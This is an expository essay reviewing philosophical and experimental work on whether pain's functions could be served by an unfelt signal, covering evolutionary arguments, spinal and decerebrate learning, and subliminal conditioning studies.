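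The signals may not have to be negative. Suppose someone adds 100 points to the value of every result in the example above, including getting nothing. After the artificial rat has eaten its pellet, the chain scores 103 and the lever 105.4, so the program still chooses the lever, because only the difference between the scores affects the choice. This supports Pearce's proposal to replace pain with dips in well-being, since a dip can steer someone without being unpleasant. Adding the points does matter for some learners, though. If the program started every untried action at 0, it might stick with the first action that scored 103 and never try the others, so its designer would have to raise the starting values too.

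Farnsworth and Elwood make a related argument about pain. As Campero summarises it, an animal that is free to choose has to predict how desirable different results would be and compare them on a single scale. On this account, pain is a state of the animal's model of itself that represents the gap between its present state and its goal. If pain is nothing more than this, a machine with the same kind of model would be in pain too, and the account gives no reason to think an unfeeling machine would choose badly.

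### Experiences as goals

Moncoucy and colleagues offer a different account of how creatures come to have ends of their own. Evolution favours whatever increases an animal's reproductive success, but no animal can measure that directly, so feelings serve as an approximate guide. Sugar, for example, tastes good because seeking it out helped animals reproduce when food was scarce. An animal can follow its feelings without knowing what they are for.

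Moncoucy and colleagues argue that feelings first guided behaviour and later became goals in themselves. People eat sugar that harms them, run ultramarathons and jump off cliffs with parachutes because they want the experience. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, often stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". They conclude that some behaviour can't be fully explained without mentioning how its results feel, and therefore that feelings aren't a mere by-product of brain activity.

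They admit that unconscious systems could in principle do the signalling. They say that this would require either an evolutionary history different from ours or something purely imaginary, such as a zombie, and they call it logically possible but not possible under the actual laws of nature. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because the laws of nature allow many evolutionary histories and also allow engineers to build things that never evolved. At most, their reasons support the claim that creatures with our history could not have managed without feeling.

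Their main argument is therefore the one about goals, but a system that feels nothing can also make its own signal a goal. The robot arm with the learned penalty tries movements until its number h falls. If one of those movements pressed the sensor against a cold pipe while the rest of the arm lay on the hot plate, h would fall and the arm would stay there, burning. Lowering h would have become its goal in place of avoiding damage, although presumably it would feel no relief.

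Moncoucy and colleagues would answer that the arm doesn't care about h. They say a simple learning program can maximise its reward without the reward mattering to it, because it isn't sensitive to its own states in the right way. If caring means being sensitive to one's own states, an engineer could try to build that sensitivity in. If it means feeling that something matters, an unfeeling machine can't care by definition, but that doesn't tell us what the machine would fail to do.

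They also point out that people who seek pleasure want the feeling and aren't trying to stimulate their opioid receptors. This is true, but the feeling could still be something in the brain, just as people who want water want H₂O whether or not they know it.

The argument may be right that nothing would be good or bad for a creature that feels nothing at all, even though it could have goals, revise them and pursue them for years. Pearce can accept this, because he wants to replace only the feeling of pain. Someone with a smart prosthesis would still enjoy her dinner and love her children, and would have plenty of her own reasons to keep her hand off the stove.

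### Keeping consciousness without the suffering

Agarwal and Edelman think the simplest way to prevent suffering in machines would be to build only machines that aren't conscious. But they expect companies to build conscious machines anyway if consciousness makes machines more effective. They therefore ask whether a machine could have consciousness and its benefits without suffering, and consider four ways to achieve this, based on Metzinger's theory.

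One option is to remove the machine's self-model, its picture of itself as the one having the experiences. They reject this because they think a machine benefits from consciousness only if it sees itself as a thing in the world and its experiences as its own.

Another option is to remove everything unpleasant. They reject this too, because the machine must prefer reaching its goals to failing. This assumes that a preference has to be felt as pleasant or unpleasant. But the program with the chain and the lever used only numbers, and it still preferred one action to the other, at least in the sense that affects behaviour.

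A machine might instead keep its self-model but recognise it as a model. People usually don't recognise their own self-model as one, and Metzinger calls it "transparent" because they see through it without noticing it. Dreamers similarly don't realise they are dreaming, except in lucid dreams. Agarwal and Edelman think a machine that was always aware of the processing behind its experiences would work much less efficiently and learn nothing useful from that awareness.

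Agarwal and Edelman favour changing what the machine takes itself to be. It would still have a self-model and states it tended to avoid, but it would identify with the bare awareness that all experiences are supposed to share. Unpleasant experiences would occur, and the machine would deal with them automatically, much as people breathe. These would not be suffering, because the machine would not regard them as happening to it. Agarwal and Edelman compare this to what Buddhist meditators aim for.

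This proposal is very speculative. Metzinger suggests that bare awareness in people comes from the brainstem system that keeps the brain awake. Agarwal and Edelman would give a machine something similar, train it to attend to the resulting signal using meditation methods, and let it read about the nature of consciousness, perhaps including their own paper. They hope that machines will be good at meditating. Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether a machine could have this kind of awareness and whether a machine that had it would still protect itself, and nobody has shown either.

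Edelman later changed his mind, arguing in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2022) that the comparison with breathing counts against the proposal. Breathing is automatic only while nothing is wrong. When someone begins to suffocate, she becomes conscious of the lack of air as panic, because she has to act at once. Edelman says that letting go of the self may work in a monastery but not in a crisis. He also thinks that a self-model helps a system work out which of its parts to credit or blame for a result. A machine that treated every mistake as the fault of none of its parts would probably learn little from its mistakes.

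Both objections are strongest for creatures like us. Edelman says that credit and blame always come with feeling "in systems like us", and that this makes our learning effective. But a program can also trace a bad result back to the step that caused it and change that step, without any sense that the mistake was its own. Edelman is discussing machines that are already conscious when he concludes that separating consciousness from suffering may be impossible without changing how the resulting state feels or how well it works.

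Agarwal and Edelman also suggest switching the self-model off when the machine doesn't need it. The machine would do routine work as a kind of zombie, incapable of suffering, while simple monitoring programs checked for trouble and restored the self-model for difficult or dangerous decisions. If this worked, the machine would have an insentient substitute for pain most of the time and could suffer only during such decisions.

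## If an unfeeling signal would do, why did pain evolve to hurt?

A robot arm can learn to avoid a hot plate, and a program can revise its plans, presumably without feeling anything. Animals could have evolved to protect themselves without feeling anything either, yet people feel pain, and many other animals probably do too. Pain also tends to occur when something is damaging the body. Since the nineteenth century, some psychologists and philosophers have argued that this timing would be very surprising unless feelings affected behaviour.

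### James's argument

In the 1870s T. H. Huxley popularised the theory that people are machines whose nerves produce feelings, but that these feelings have no effect on what people do. The psychologist William James replied in *Are We Automata?* (1879) that consciousness is probably useful, because it developed gradually as animals evolved, as useful organs do.

James looked for the use of consciousness in a weakness of large brains. A beheaded frog twitches its legs whenever acid touches its skin. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres is almost as predictable, and croaks once each time someone pinches it under the arms. Nobody can predict what an intact frog will do. That makes it more adaptable, but James thought such a brain would be as likely to do something crazy as something sensible unless something biased it towards what was good for the animal. He compared its actions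 to throws of dice and suggested that consciousness loads the dice. However, stored numbers can also bias choices, as they did in the program that chose between a chain and a lever. A flexible brain needs some way to rank its options, but it doesn't follow from James's argument that the ranking has to be felt.

Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, quote another of his arguments, which has lasted better. James noticed that harmful things generally hurt and beneficial things generally please. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, and acted on the enjoyment, would put its head under water and live for four or five minutes. But if feelings did nothing, an animal could enjoy suffocating and still come up for air. Burns might be thrilling and breathing might be agony, and the animal would have just as many young. The argument runs roughly as follows:

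1. Harmful events mostly feel bad, and useful ones mostly feel good.
2. Natural selection can explain this match only if feelings affect what animals do.
3. Without selection, the match would be an extraordinary coincidence.
4. So feelings probably affect what animals do.

The biologist Thurston Lacalli gives a reason to think the coincidence is even less likely. In *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024), he suggests that a mutation or two might be enough to make an unconscious process conscious, but would hardly produce many distinguishable experiences at once. Those would have to develop over generations, and selection can shape them only if they have some link to behaviour, as he explains in *Consciousness and its hard problems* (2023).

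### Feeling as a by-product

Epiphenomenalists reply that selection often preserves useless traits. In 1982, Frank Jackson gave the example of the polar bear's coat. Its weight doesn't help the bear, but its warmth does, and a thick, warm coat is heavy. In the same way, pain might accompany a useful process in the brain without contributing to it. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Pearce quotes, suggests that consciousness may have been a "free-rider" on genes for complex information processing.

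This could explain why animals feel anything, but it doesn't explain the match that James noticed. Physics explains why a thick coat weighs more than a thin one, but nothing comparable explains why the processes that make animals avoid fire hurt rather than feel pleasant. An epiphenomenalist can say that a law of nature links such processes with unpleasantness, so that selection for avoidance brought the right feelings along with it. This is consistent, but a law that linked them with pleasure would have served the animals equally well, so the epiphenomenalist has to accept the match as a coincidence.

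Perhaps only part of pain is a by-product. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, summarise work by Irina Mikhalevich, who treats sensory experience and its pleasantness or unpleasantness as separate traits. She thinks one could conceivably be an adaptation and the other a by-product of it. Selection might then have favoured feeling a burn's location and heat, with the unpleasantness arising as a by-product. James's argument counts most heavily against this version, because the unpleasantness is the part of pain that corresponds so closely to damage.

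### If the feeling is the process

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, describe the possibility that consciousness is an inseparable part of an adaptation, which would make it neither an adaptation in its own right nor a useless by-product. Many physicalists go further and say that pain is a process in the brain. If they are right, selection for the process was selection for the pain, and the pain has all the effects that the process has. Evolution could not have kept the process and left out the feeling, because they would be the same thing, as water and H₂O are.

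Some physicalists can explain the match between feeling and harm more easily than others. If hurting consists partly in being driven away from something, as functionalists think, then burns could not have thrilled people while driving them away in the same manner. But if each feeling is a particular kind of brain activity, whatever that activity causes, then the activity that feels delightful could have been the one that made animals pull back from fires. It would have protected them just as well, so the match would again be a coincidence. Even James assumes that pleasure attracts and pain repels when he describes what would happen to an animal that enjoyed suffocating. His argument therefore gives some support to philosophers who tie the unpleasantness of pain to its role.

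One can accept that feelings have effects without accepting physicalism. In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, Zietsch (2024) links consciousness to associative learning. He thinks his account is compatible with physicalism, dualism and panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter), but not with epiphenomenalism.

### Pearce's difficulty

In an essay on DeGrazia's book about animals, Pearce raises a problem for his own programme. If unfelt nociception would do the same job as pain, he finds it hard to understand why selection didn't favour it. Animals have had many millions of generations in which even small advantages could spread. In the simplest model of selection, a trait with a 1% advantage spreads from 1% of a population to 99% in a little over 900 generations.

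But selection would favour the unfelt version only if feeling put an animal at a disadvantage. If two mechanisms had the same effects and used the same energy, selection would favour neither. The philosopher Colin McGinn notes in *Evolution of Pain* that an animal in pain often moves badly, and that its cries may reveal its weakness to a predator. However, an unfelt state that protected a broken leg equally well would also make the animal limp, and a cry made without feeling would be just as loud. Nobody has shown that the feeling itself adds a further disadvantage, so Pearce's difficulty may be smaller than he thinks.

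*Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that consciousness began with pain, even though pain's message, to fight or flee, is already available at the first junction between nerve cells in the central nervous system. It is unclear why a message available so early should also hurt. McGinn asks why a squashed toe doesn't just cause a painless reflex. The only reason he can think of is that pain helps animals behave flexibly while an injury lasts, but he can't see why they would need pain for that.

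An anonymous reader of McGinn's blog objected that information about harm would be too weak to replace pain, because people know junk food is bad for them and eat it anyway. The reader is right that information alone may change nothing. According to Fitch and colleagues, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey similarly thinks that sensations have to matter to us, or we could easily overlook them. But a fuse cuts the current whether or not anyone is paying attention. A signal must reliably control behaviour to protect anything, and it is a further claim that only a felt signal can do that.

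### Pain as the price of a bid

*What is consciousness and what it is for* points out that many proposals about the function of consciousness leave out how it feels. In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) try to explain what the hurt itself contributes. They don't think it is enough to say that feeling motivates animals, because an engineer can give a self-driving car a strong tendency to avoid danger without giving it feelings.

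They borrow their answer from a theory about signals between animals. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's tail is a trustworthy signal because it is a burden only a fit male can bear. Kolodny and colleagues think something similar happens inside a single brain, which they describe as containing many competing processes, or "actors", that each promote one plan. When someone reaches into a bramble for blackberries, one actor promotes pulling back and another promotes reaching further. Each actor has an account, which reflects how far past results have justified its confidence. To bid for control of the body, an actor has to pay a cost in advance, which is the same for every actor. Another process, the "critic", assesses the result and pays or fines the actor that was in control. Actors that bid too confidently lose more than they earn, until they can no longer afford to compete.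 On this theory, the pain of the thorns is the payment an actor makes in order to bid.

Suppose, for illustration and leaving out the fines, that each bid uses up 3 points and the critic gives 6 points after a success and none after a failure. A plan that works three times in four gains an average of 0.75 × 6 − 3 = 1.5 points per bid. A plan that works once in four loses an average of 1.5 points per bid, so if it starts with 12 points, it will typically run out after about eight bids. If bids used no points, even this plan would gain an average of 1.5 points per bid and could keep bidding forever.

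Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the actors are loops of nerve fibres connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They predict that researchers will find signals there for how much each actor can bid. Pain should lower these signals, which should be distinct from the brain's reward signals.

If researchers find such signals, that will be evidence that pain works as a cost, but not that the cost has to hurt. In the example, the cost is a subtraction of 3 from a number, and a peacock's tail uses energy and puts him at risk whether or not he feels its weight. Kolodny and colleagues argue that the special function of pain can't be to motivate, to teach avoidance or to assign blame for bad results, because a system could do all of these with information alone. The same reasoning counts against their own proposal, since a system could also track its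 actors' costs with information alone.

They discuss both problems briefly. They say their subject is pain's function, and to explain why the penalty is felt, they appeal to a theory that identifies feelings with certain patterns of change in a system's internal states. They also ask why pain should be better than wiring the critic to suppress the actor that made the mistake, and answer, "It isn't necessarily." They think animals may at first have regulated their behaviour without pain, until a process arose that amounted to feeling it.

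### Pain and free choice

In *Why it hurts*, Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) argue that only animals that choose freely need pain. An animal that follows fixed rules, however complicated, can protect itself without pain. Predicting what will happen next doesn't require pain either, because a simple machine can do it. Pain becomes useful when an animal compares the likely results of several actions on a single scale. Pain then gives an injury high priority but still lets the animal put something else first, such as escaping a predator.

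In the proposed mechanism, nociception widens the gap between the animal's present state and its goal, as both are represented in its model of itself. The wider gap triggers the release of hormones that make escape and guarding easier to set off and other actions harder.

Farnsworth and Elwood cite experiments on hermit crabs and goldfish. When researchers gave 123 crabs the same electric shock inside their shells, 61 left, and 29 of those groomed the place where they had been shocked. In other experiments, whether a crab left depended on how good its shell was and whether it could smell a predator. Goldfish spent more time feeding where they received shocks if they were hungry, and less if the shocks were stronger. Farnsworth and Elwood doubt that a built-in algorithm could produce such trade-offs, partly because the animals seem to make them in new situations.

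These experiments are good evidence that crabs and fish do more than follow reflexes, but weaker evidence that the animals' scale is made of feelings. Farnsworth and Elwood say that the scale needs a good and a bad direction and different intensities, but a number with a plus or minus sign has both. They also cite learning programs that do better with simulated emotions, which suggests that such a scale is useful even if nobody feels anything. Free choice is also hard to distinguish from following an algorithm. Farnsworth and Elwood mention an artificial network of 70 units that learned to solve a maze, to show that their mechanism wouldn't need an impossibly large brain. The network has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to list, but it is still a machine that runs through a finite number of states.

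A study of squid comes closer to showing that pain helps animals survive. Injured squid made extra efforts to escape from predators, and they survived at almost twice the rate of squid that had been anaesthetised when injured. But the anaesthetic presumably blocked the nerve signals as well as any feeling, so the study can't show which of the two helped. Cases of congenital analgesia have the same limitation.

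### What a unique function would show

Fitch and colleagues argue that if feeling has any unique function, the intuition behind zombies is false. Natural selection acts only on what animals do, so feeling can be an adaptation only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a burn has to hurt for us to learn to avoid the stove. A creature that felt no hurt might shout and pull its hand away, but it wouldn't avoid the stove afterwards, so it wouldn't behave exactly as a person does.

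A function that only felt pain could perform would be just as bad for Pearce, because no unfeeling device could take it over. The argument depends on that uniqueness, but experiments would have trouble showing it, since people who felt a burn would also differ in their brain activity from people who didn't. Someone who believes in philosophical zombies would say that the brain activity caused the learning, and that we can imagine it without the hurt. Fitch and colleagues admit that their question could seem to assume that this view is wrong. They are betting that science will explain consciousness as it explained life, which people once attributed to a divine spark.

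### The alternatives that never evolved

If James was right that pain spread because it hurts, then the hurt changed our ancestors' behaviour for the better. This wouldn't show that only hurt could have done so, because selection acts only on variants that actually occur in a population, and an unfeeling signal may never have been among them.

To explain why consciousness evolved, we only need to find a function for which it was better than the available alternatives. Lacalli uses this standard in one part of his paper, but elsewhere he says consciousness must be better than every possible unconscious mechanism, which is more than selection requires. He also accepts that other mechanisms could in principle provide the general benefits he attributes to consciousness, such as letting an animal change its behaviour within its own lifetime.

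Fitch and colleagues compare research on consciousness to research on flight. Feathers evolved in dinosaurs before any of them could fly, and selection later shaped some feathers for flying. Bats and aeroplanes fly without feathers. Someone who knew the whole history of feathers would understand why birds have them, but would still have to look at bats and aeroplanes to find out whether flying requires feathers.

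A lineage may also be unable to abandon a solution once it has evolved. Kolodny and colleagues compare pain to the noisy begging of chicks. Less noise might suit the whole family better, but a chick that kept quiet while its siblings begged would go hungry. Similarly, animals whose behaviour already depended on pain might have done worse with a little less of it, even if some completely painless design would have served them equally well. Unlike an engineer, evolution can't start again from nothing, so it could reach such a design only through intermediate animals that survived and reproduced.

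## Which of pain's jobs get done without awareness?

Although nobody can rerun evolution with an unfeeling signal in place of pain, researchers can look for cases where one of pain's functions continues when the feeling is presumably gone. Withdrawal is the simplest of these functions.

### Pulling away

After their spinal cords are severed, cats, rats and people still pull a leg away from something harmful, although no signal from the leg can reach the brain. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, collect many such cases to work out which behaviour could show that fish feel pain.

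Anaesthetised animals sometimes move when a surgeon cuts them. Meyer (2015), in *Physiologic Measures of Animal Stress during Transitional States of Consciousness*, explains that this movement is a spinal reflex, though vets used to take it as a sign that the dose was too low. Anaesthetics stop the reflex mainly by acting on the spinal cord. In people and animals, they block awareness at less than half the concentration needed to stop movement, so at doses in between, a patient may jerk away from the scalpel without feeling anything.

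Patients' memories are a poor test of whether they felt pain under anaesthesia, because anaesthetics also prevent new memories and patients may have felt pain they can't recall. Brain recordings are better evidence. According to Meyer, patients can move even during burst suppression, a pattern of electrical activity in the brain that is always accompanied by unconsciousness.

It is less certain that patients in a vegetative state feel nothing. Pistoia and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave 15 such patients strong electrical stimulation to a nerve in the arm and scanned their brains. The stimulation activated the thalamus and the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the skin, but not other areas that respond in healthy people, such as the insula. That part of the cortex also seemed disconnected from regions that many researchers think are necessary for awareness.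 But a later study with a similar method found activity in more of the cortex. Doctors also misdiagnose about 40% of patients with disorders of consciousness, and brain scans have shown that a few patients who never respond outwardly can follow instructions, such as to imagine playing tennis. Such patients could be in pain and unable to show it.

### Crying out and guarding

Decerebrate animals have lost the cerebrum and some of the structures beneath it, but keep the lower brainstem. Most scientists assume these animals feel no pain. If someone hurts a decerebrate rat, it cries out, turns towards the injury, licks or bites it, and may try to escape or attack. When the harm stops, the rat goes straight back to grooming or sitting quietly. Afterwards, a normal rat keeps still, goes on licking the injury and avoids the experimenter.

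A cry and a brief lick therefore don't need the forebrain, but lasting guarding apparently does. But the operation removes much more than feeling. For example, it takes out the hippocampus, which is important for memory, so the rat might stop guarding the injury for reasons unrelated to feeling.

One part of guarding, tenderness around an injury, also occurs in much simpler systems. A light touch there causes a stronger reaction than before, which probably protects the animal while it heals. Walters (2018), in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, describes this in *Aplysia*, a large marine snail. A single electric shock makes the snail withdraw more strongly from later touches for hours, and several shocks spread over hours or days can do so for weeks. Researchers reproduced part of the process by growing the snail's nociceptors and motor neurons together in a dish. When they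 repeatedly added serotonin, which the snail's body releases after a shock, the connections between the cells stayed stronger for a day or longer. Few people would say that the cells in the dish felt pain, but a stronger connection between cells is also much simpler than guarding a broken ankle.

### A spinal cord that learns

As Allen noted, a rat's severed spinal cord can still learn from shocks to the hind legs. The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues tested this in two groups of rats whose spinal cords they had cut. Each rat in the first group received a shock to a hind leg whenever it let the leg down. Each rat in the second group was paired with one from the first and received shocks at the same moments, whatever its own leg was doing. The rats that could control the shocks learned to keep the leg raised, but their partners did not.

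The partners matter because a shock might make a leg muscle contract for a while even if the rat learns nothing. Both groups got the same shocks at the same times, so only the link between leg position and shock can explain the difference. Mason and Lavery add that a rat that has learned with one leg learns faster with the other.

However, the rats only adjusted a movement they already made in response to a shock. Mason and Lavery distinguish this from learning an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, and quote Grau's group as saying there is no evidence that the spinal cord can learn such actions.

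Animals that still have a brainstem can learn a little more. Decerebrate pigeons have learned to peck a key only when a light signals that pecking will bring food. But decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to escape a tank of water, while rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded. People in pain often learn new actions, such as how to open a jar with a sprained wrist, so decerebrate animals retain only a small part of pain's role in learning.

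### Learning from symbols that nobody sees

In experiments on people, researchers hide a stimulus instead of removing part of the brain. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues had 20 people play for money in a scanner. On each trial, a symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images that stopped people from seeing it, a technique called masking. The players then chose between a safe response, which never won or lost anything, and a risky one, which won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third. A picture of a coin or a crossed-out coin then showed them whether they had won or lost.

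By the end, the players responded correctly 63% of the time. They won £7.50 on average, while guessing would have won nothing. To test awareness, the researchers showed the players two masked symbols in turn and asked whether they could see a difference. The players were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they recognised none of them but tended to prefer the ones that had won them money.

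Pessiglione and colleagues modelled this learning with a simple rule. Q is the value that a player expects from taking the risk after a given symbol, and R is the result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

*new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (R − old Q)*

Q starts at 0.1, so one win raises it to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. After ten wins, Q is about 0.69 and the modelled probability of taking the risk is about 68%. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward, followed the values in the model.

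*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reports similar learning with masked arrows. People took the risk about 65% of the time after the arrow that won money and about 40% of the time after the arrow that lost it, a large effect (η² = 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1). Another 22 people showed no learning when a shape on the other side of the screen drew their attention away just before the arrow appeared.

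Lina Skora and her colleagues have repeatedly failed to find such learning. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments. The first used masked symbols, with money as the reward. The second hid the symbols using a method that let the symbol, the action and the result overlap in time, and replaced the money with a basic reward of the kind food provides. Neither experiment produced learning without awareness.

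In these later studies, the researchers checked awareness more strictly. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, asked people after every choice whether the symbol had been symmetrical, and whether they had any confidence in their answer or were guessing. They discarded every trial on which someone was both right and confident, about 17% of the total, and excluded people who were aware on more than a quarter of trials. The remaining people showed no sign of learning, including in their heartbeats. The gap between heartbeats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win when people had seen the symbol, but the difference was less than a millisecond when they hadn't.

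Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2008 experiment with its original design in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*. This was a registered replication, so they committed to a plan before collecting the data. They failed to reproduce the original result and found evidence against unconscious learning, according to the entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* in FORRT's collection of replications. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) got the same result in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*.

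In the table of main results, d′ measures how well people's choices distinguished the winning symbol from the losing one, with 0 meaning not at all. The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit learning and no learning. By convention, a value below about a third is evidence for no learning, and one above 3 is evidence for learning.

| Experiment | People analysed | When researchers tested awareness | Learning from masked symbols |
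|---|---|---|---|
| Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) | 20 | Before and after the task | 63% correct |
| Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) | 21 | After the task | d′ = 0.449 |
| Skora and colleagues (2022) | 27 | On every trial | d′ = 0.07, Bayes factor 0.266 |
| Skora and colleagues (2024) | 25 | On every trial | d′ = 0.03, Bayes factor 0.06 |

The 2022 result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the hypothesis of no learning against an expected effect of about 0.7, estimated from the 2008 study. If they had expected an effect of less than 0.6, such as the 0.449 that Mastropasqua and Turatto found, the same data would have been inconclusive. People also showed no clear learning on trials where they saw the symbol. The 2024 experiment is better on both points. Its conclusion holds for any expected effect above about 0.32, and people who could see the symbols learned very well, with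 a d′ of 2.90.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that people in the earlier experiments occasionally saw something. Suppose a player in the 2008 experiment saw the symbol on 26% of trials, chose correctly on those and guessed on the rest. She would be right on 26% + 37% = 63% of trials, which is what Pessiglione and colleagues found. But the awareness test required her to compare two symbols. With the same 26% chance of seeing each symbol, she would see both about 7% of the time and get about 53% right, which is hard to tell from guessing. The players got 48%, give or take 3 points, so this explanation fits only loosely. Pessiglione and colleagues admit that people could in principle have learned from tiny fragments of the flashing pattern.

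Skora's masks may also have hidden the symbols so well that too little information reached the brain for anyone to learn from, consciously or not. In the 2024 study, people who had learned what to do with visible symbols could no longer do it once masks hid the symbols. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) built strong habits by training people over 400 trials to take or refuse pictures of ice cream when they saw certain symbols. When the researchers masked the symbols, the 75 people whose results they analysed responded no better than chance and showed no trace of the habit. This might mean that people need awareness to act on a symbol, or just that the masks let through too little information to act on. Skora and colleagues reply that people have learned simple associations between hidden stimuli of similar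 contrast.

Timing probably isn't the explanation. The gap between the symbol and the result was about two seconds in the 2022 experiment and at least three in the 2008 experiment.

The evidence now favours Skora's view that people learn little or nothing about what to do from a symbol they can't see, although most of the failed attempts to show such learning come from one overlapping group of researchers. For the question about pain, however, what the experiments tested matters more than who is right.

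### The symbol was hidden but the coin was not

In all these experiments, the symbol that determines which Q changes was hidden, but players saw R, the win or loss. If people still learn, the cue doesn't have to be conscious, while a failure to learn would mean that perhaps it does. Either way, the experiments don't show whether people have to feel the good or bad outcome to learn from it.

With pain, the cue is usually visible. Someone who burns her hand on a stove can see the stove, and so could someone with an insentient substitute for pain. The question is whether the burn could teach her to avoid the stove if she didn't feel it. Even if Skora is right that people need to be aware of the stove to learn this, Pearce could still be right that they don't need to feel the burn.

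Mason and Lavery describe a study that comes closer to this question. People who had once been addicted to opioids pressed a lever to get very small doses of morphine, which they said they couldn't feel. They knew what they were doing but apparently didn't feel the reward. Mason and Lavery include the study among experiments in which people already had instructions for the task, so it doesn't show that an unfelt reward can teach someone a new action. These people had also felt the effects of opioids many times before. And an unfelt punishment might work differently from an unfelt reward.

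Mason and Lavery cite research in which animals learned to avoid a flavour even though experimenters had made them ill under anaesthesia. If the illness passed before the animals woke up, they learned from a bad outcome without feeling it. A supporter of Dickinson and Balleine's theory could reply that feeling still contributed later, when the animals tasted the flavour again and found it disgusting.

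In a 2012 experiment by Becker and colleagues, people could adjust the temperature of something touching their hand, and the heat could be painful. The researchers asked them to keep the temperature steady, but used changes in it to train them to do something else, such as putting up with more and more heat. People learned this whether or not they could report the changes that were training them. But they could presumably feel heat on their hands throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn this way without an unpleasant feeling.

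Mason and Lavery propose a better test, in which people get a lever, a button and a switch with hardly any instructions. One would produce a reward too faint to notice, such as a tiny dose of a drug. Another would produce a punishment that also goes unnoticed, such as a masked picture of an angry face, and the third would do nothing. If people came to prefer the rewarding one and avoid the punishing one, they would have learned new actions from outcomes they didn't report feeling. Mason and Lavery knew of no experiment that had settled whether this can happen.

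Pictures that people don't consciously see can also affect how they weigh effort against reward. In experiments that Mason and Lavery review, people gripped a handle harder when a masked picture showed a larger sum of money. In another experiment, eating beforehand changed how hard people worked after masked pictures of pizza or pie. Adjusting effort to a reward is part of what a cook does when she holds on to a hot dish. But the people in these experiments knew why they were gripping the handle, and only the size or kind of reward was hidden. There is no similar evidence that people can weigh an injury they don't feel against a meal.

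### Which signs of pain survive the test?

Mason and Lavery argue that a response is not good evidence of feeling if it can occur in a plant, a disconnected spinal cord, a decerebrate animal or a person who is unaware of the stimulus. Many of the usual signs of pain in fish fail this test.

| Supposed sign of pain | Who shows it without feeling, as far as anyone knows | Good evidence of pain? |
|---|---|---|
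| Pulling away | Cats, rats and people with severed spinal cords | No |
| Turning to an injury and licking it | Decerebrate rats | No |
| Reacting less after a painkiller | Rats with severed spinal cords; mimosa plants | No |
| Reacting to a signal that came before a shock | Decerebrate cats; sleeping people | No |
| Adjusting a reflex to avoid a shock | Rats with severed spinal cords | No |
| Learning a new, arbitrary action to avoid harm | No convincing case | Perhaps |
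| Reporting an inner state by choosing a lever | No convincing case, if the choice is reliable | Perhaps |

Mason and Lavery object to treating a long list of weak signs as strong evidence. If a creature that feels nothing would be just as likely to show each sign, the list adds no evidence. But their rule can be too strict if it treats every version of a response as the same. A decerebrate rat stops licking its injury at once, while a normal rat continues, so prolonged care of an injury might still be a useful sign even though a single lick is not.

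The last row of the table concerns report, which may not require language. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever when a drug is affecting them and another when it isn't. Rats trained to press a certain lever during an alcohol hangover also pressed it during morphine withdrawal, and after their day was shifted by eight hours to imitate jet lag. Rats with arthritis, which is probably painful, were better at detecting aspirin.

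Mason and Lavery caution that these rats may not have been reporting how they felt, because people who say they are only guessing can also choose correctly more often than chance. They suggest requiring more than 90% correct choices, since unaware people manage 60 or 70% at best. They would also penalize wrong answers and let the animal decline to answer. A delay before the choice might help too. People with a rare condition called numbsense can point to where someone is touching them without feeling the touch, but they lose this ability if they have to wait.

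Mason and Lavery leave open whether fish feel anything. Goldfish have learned to push a lever for food, which would be evidence of feeling if learning an arbitrary action requires feeling. Nobody knows whether it does, so Mason and Lavery recommend treating fish as if they could suffer.

### Unreported and unfelt

Most of the evidence from people relies on what they say, and someone may feel something without reporting it. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* describes a disagreement about how to test awareness. Some researchers ask people what they experienced. Others ask them to choose between answers, and count them as unaware only if they do no better than chance. People with numbsense count as unaware on the first test but not on the second.

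More lenient tests often detect more awareness. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* discusses an experiment by Schultz and Helmstetter on people who were supposedly unaware of which signal came before a shock. By a more lenient standard, 6 of 10 knew something about it. Such undetected awareness is a problem for claims that people learned unconsciously. It is much less of a problem for Skora, whose participants didn't learn even though such awareness would have made learning easier.

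The morphine study has the same weakness. Someone who says she can't feel a dose may mean she doesn't feel drugged. She could still be slightly more comfortable and press the lever again for that reason.

A man with a severed spinal cord says that he feels nothing when his leg jerks away from a pin. His brain receives no signals from the leg, and the cord can't report anything. His words are therefore good evidence that he isn't in pain, but we can't learn from them whether the cord has some faint feeling of its own. Most researchers think it doesn't, and they are probably right, but they are relying on a general view about which parts of the nervous system produce feeling.

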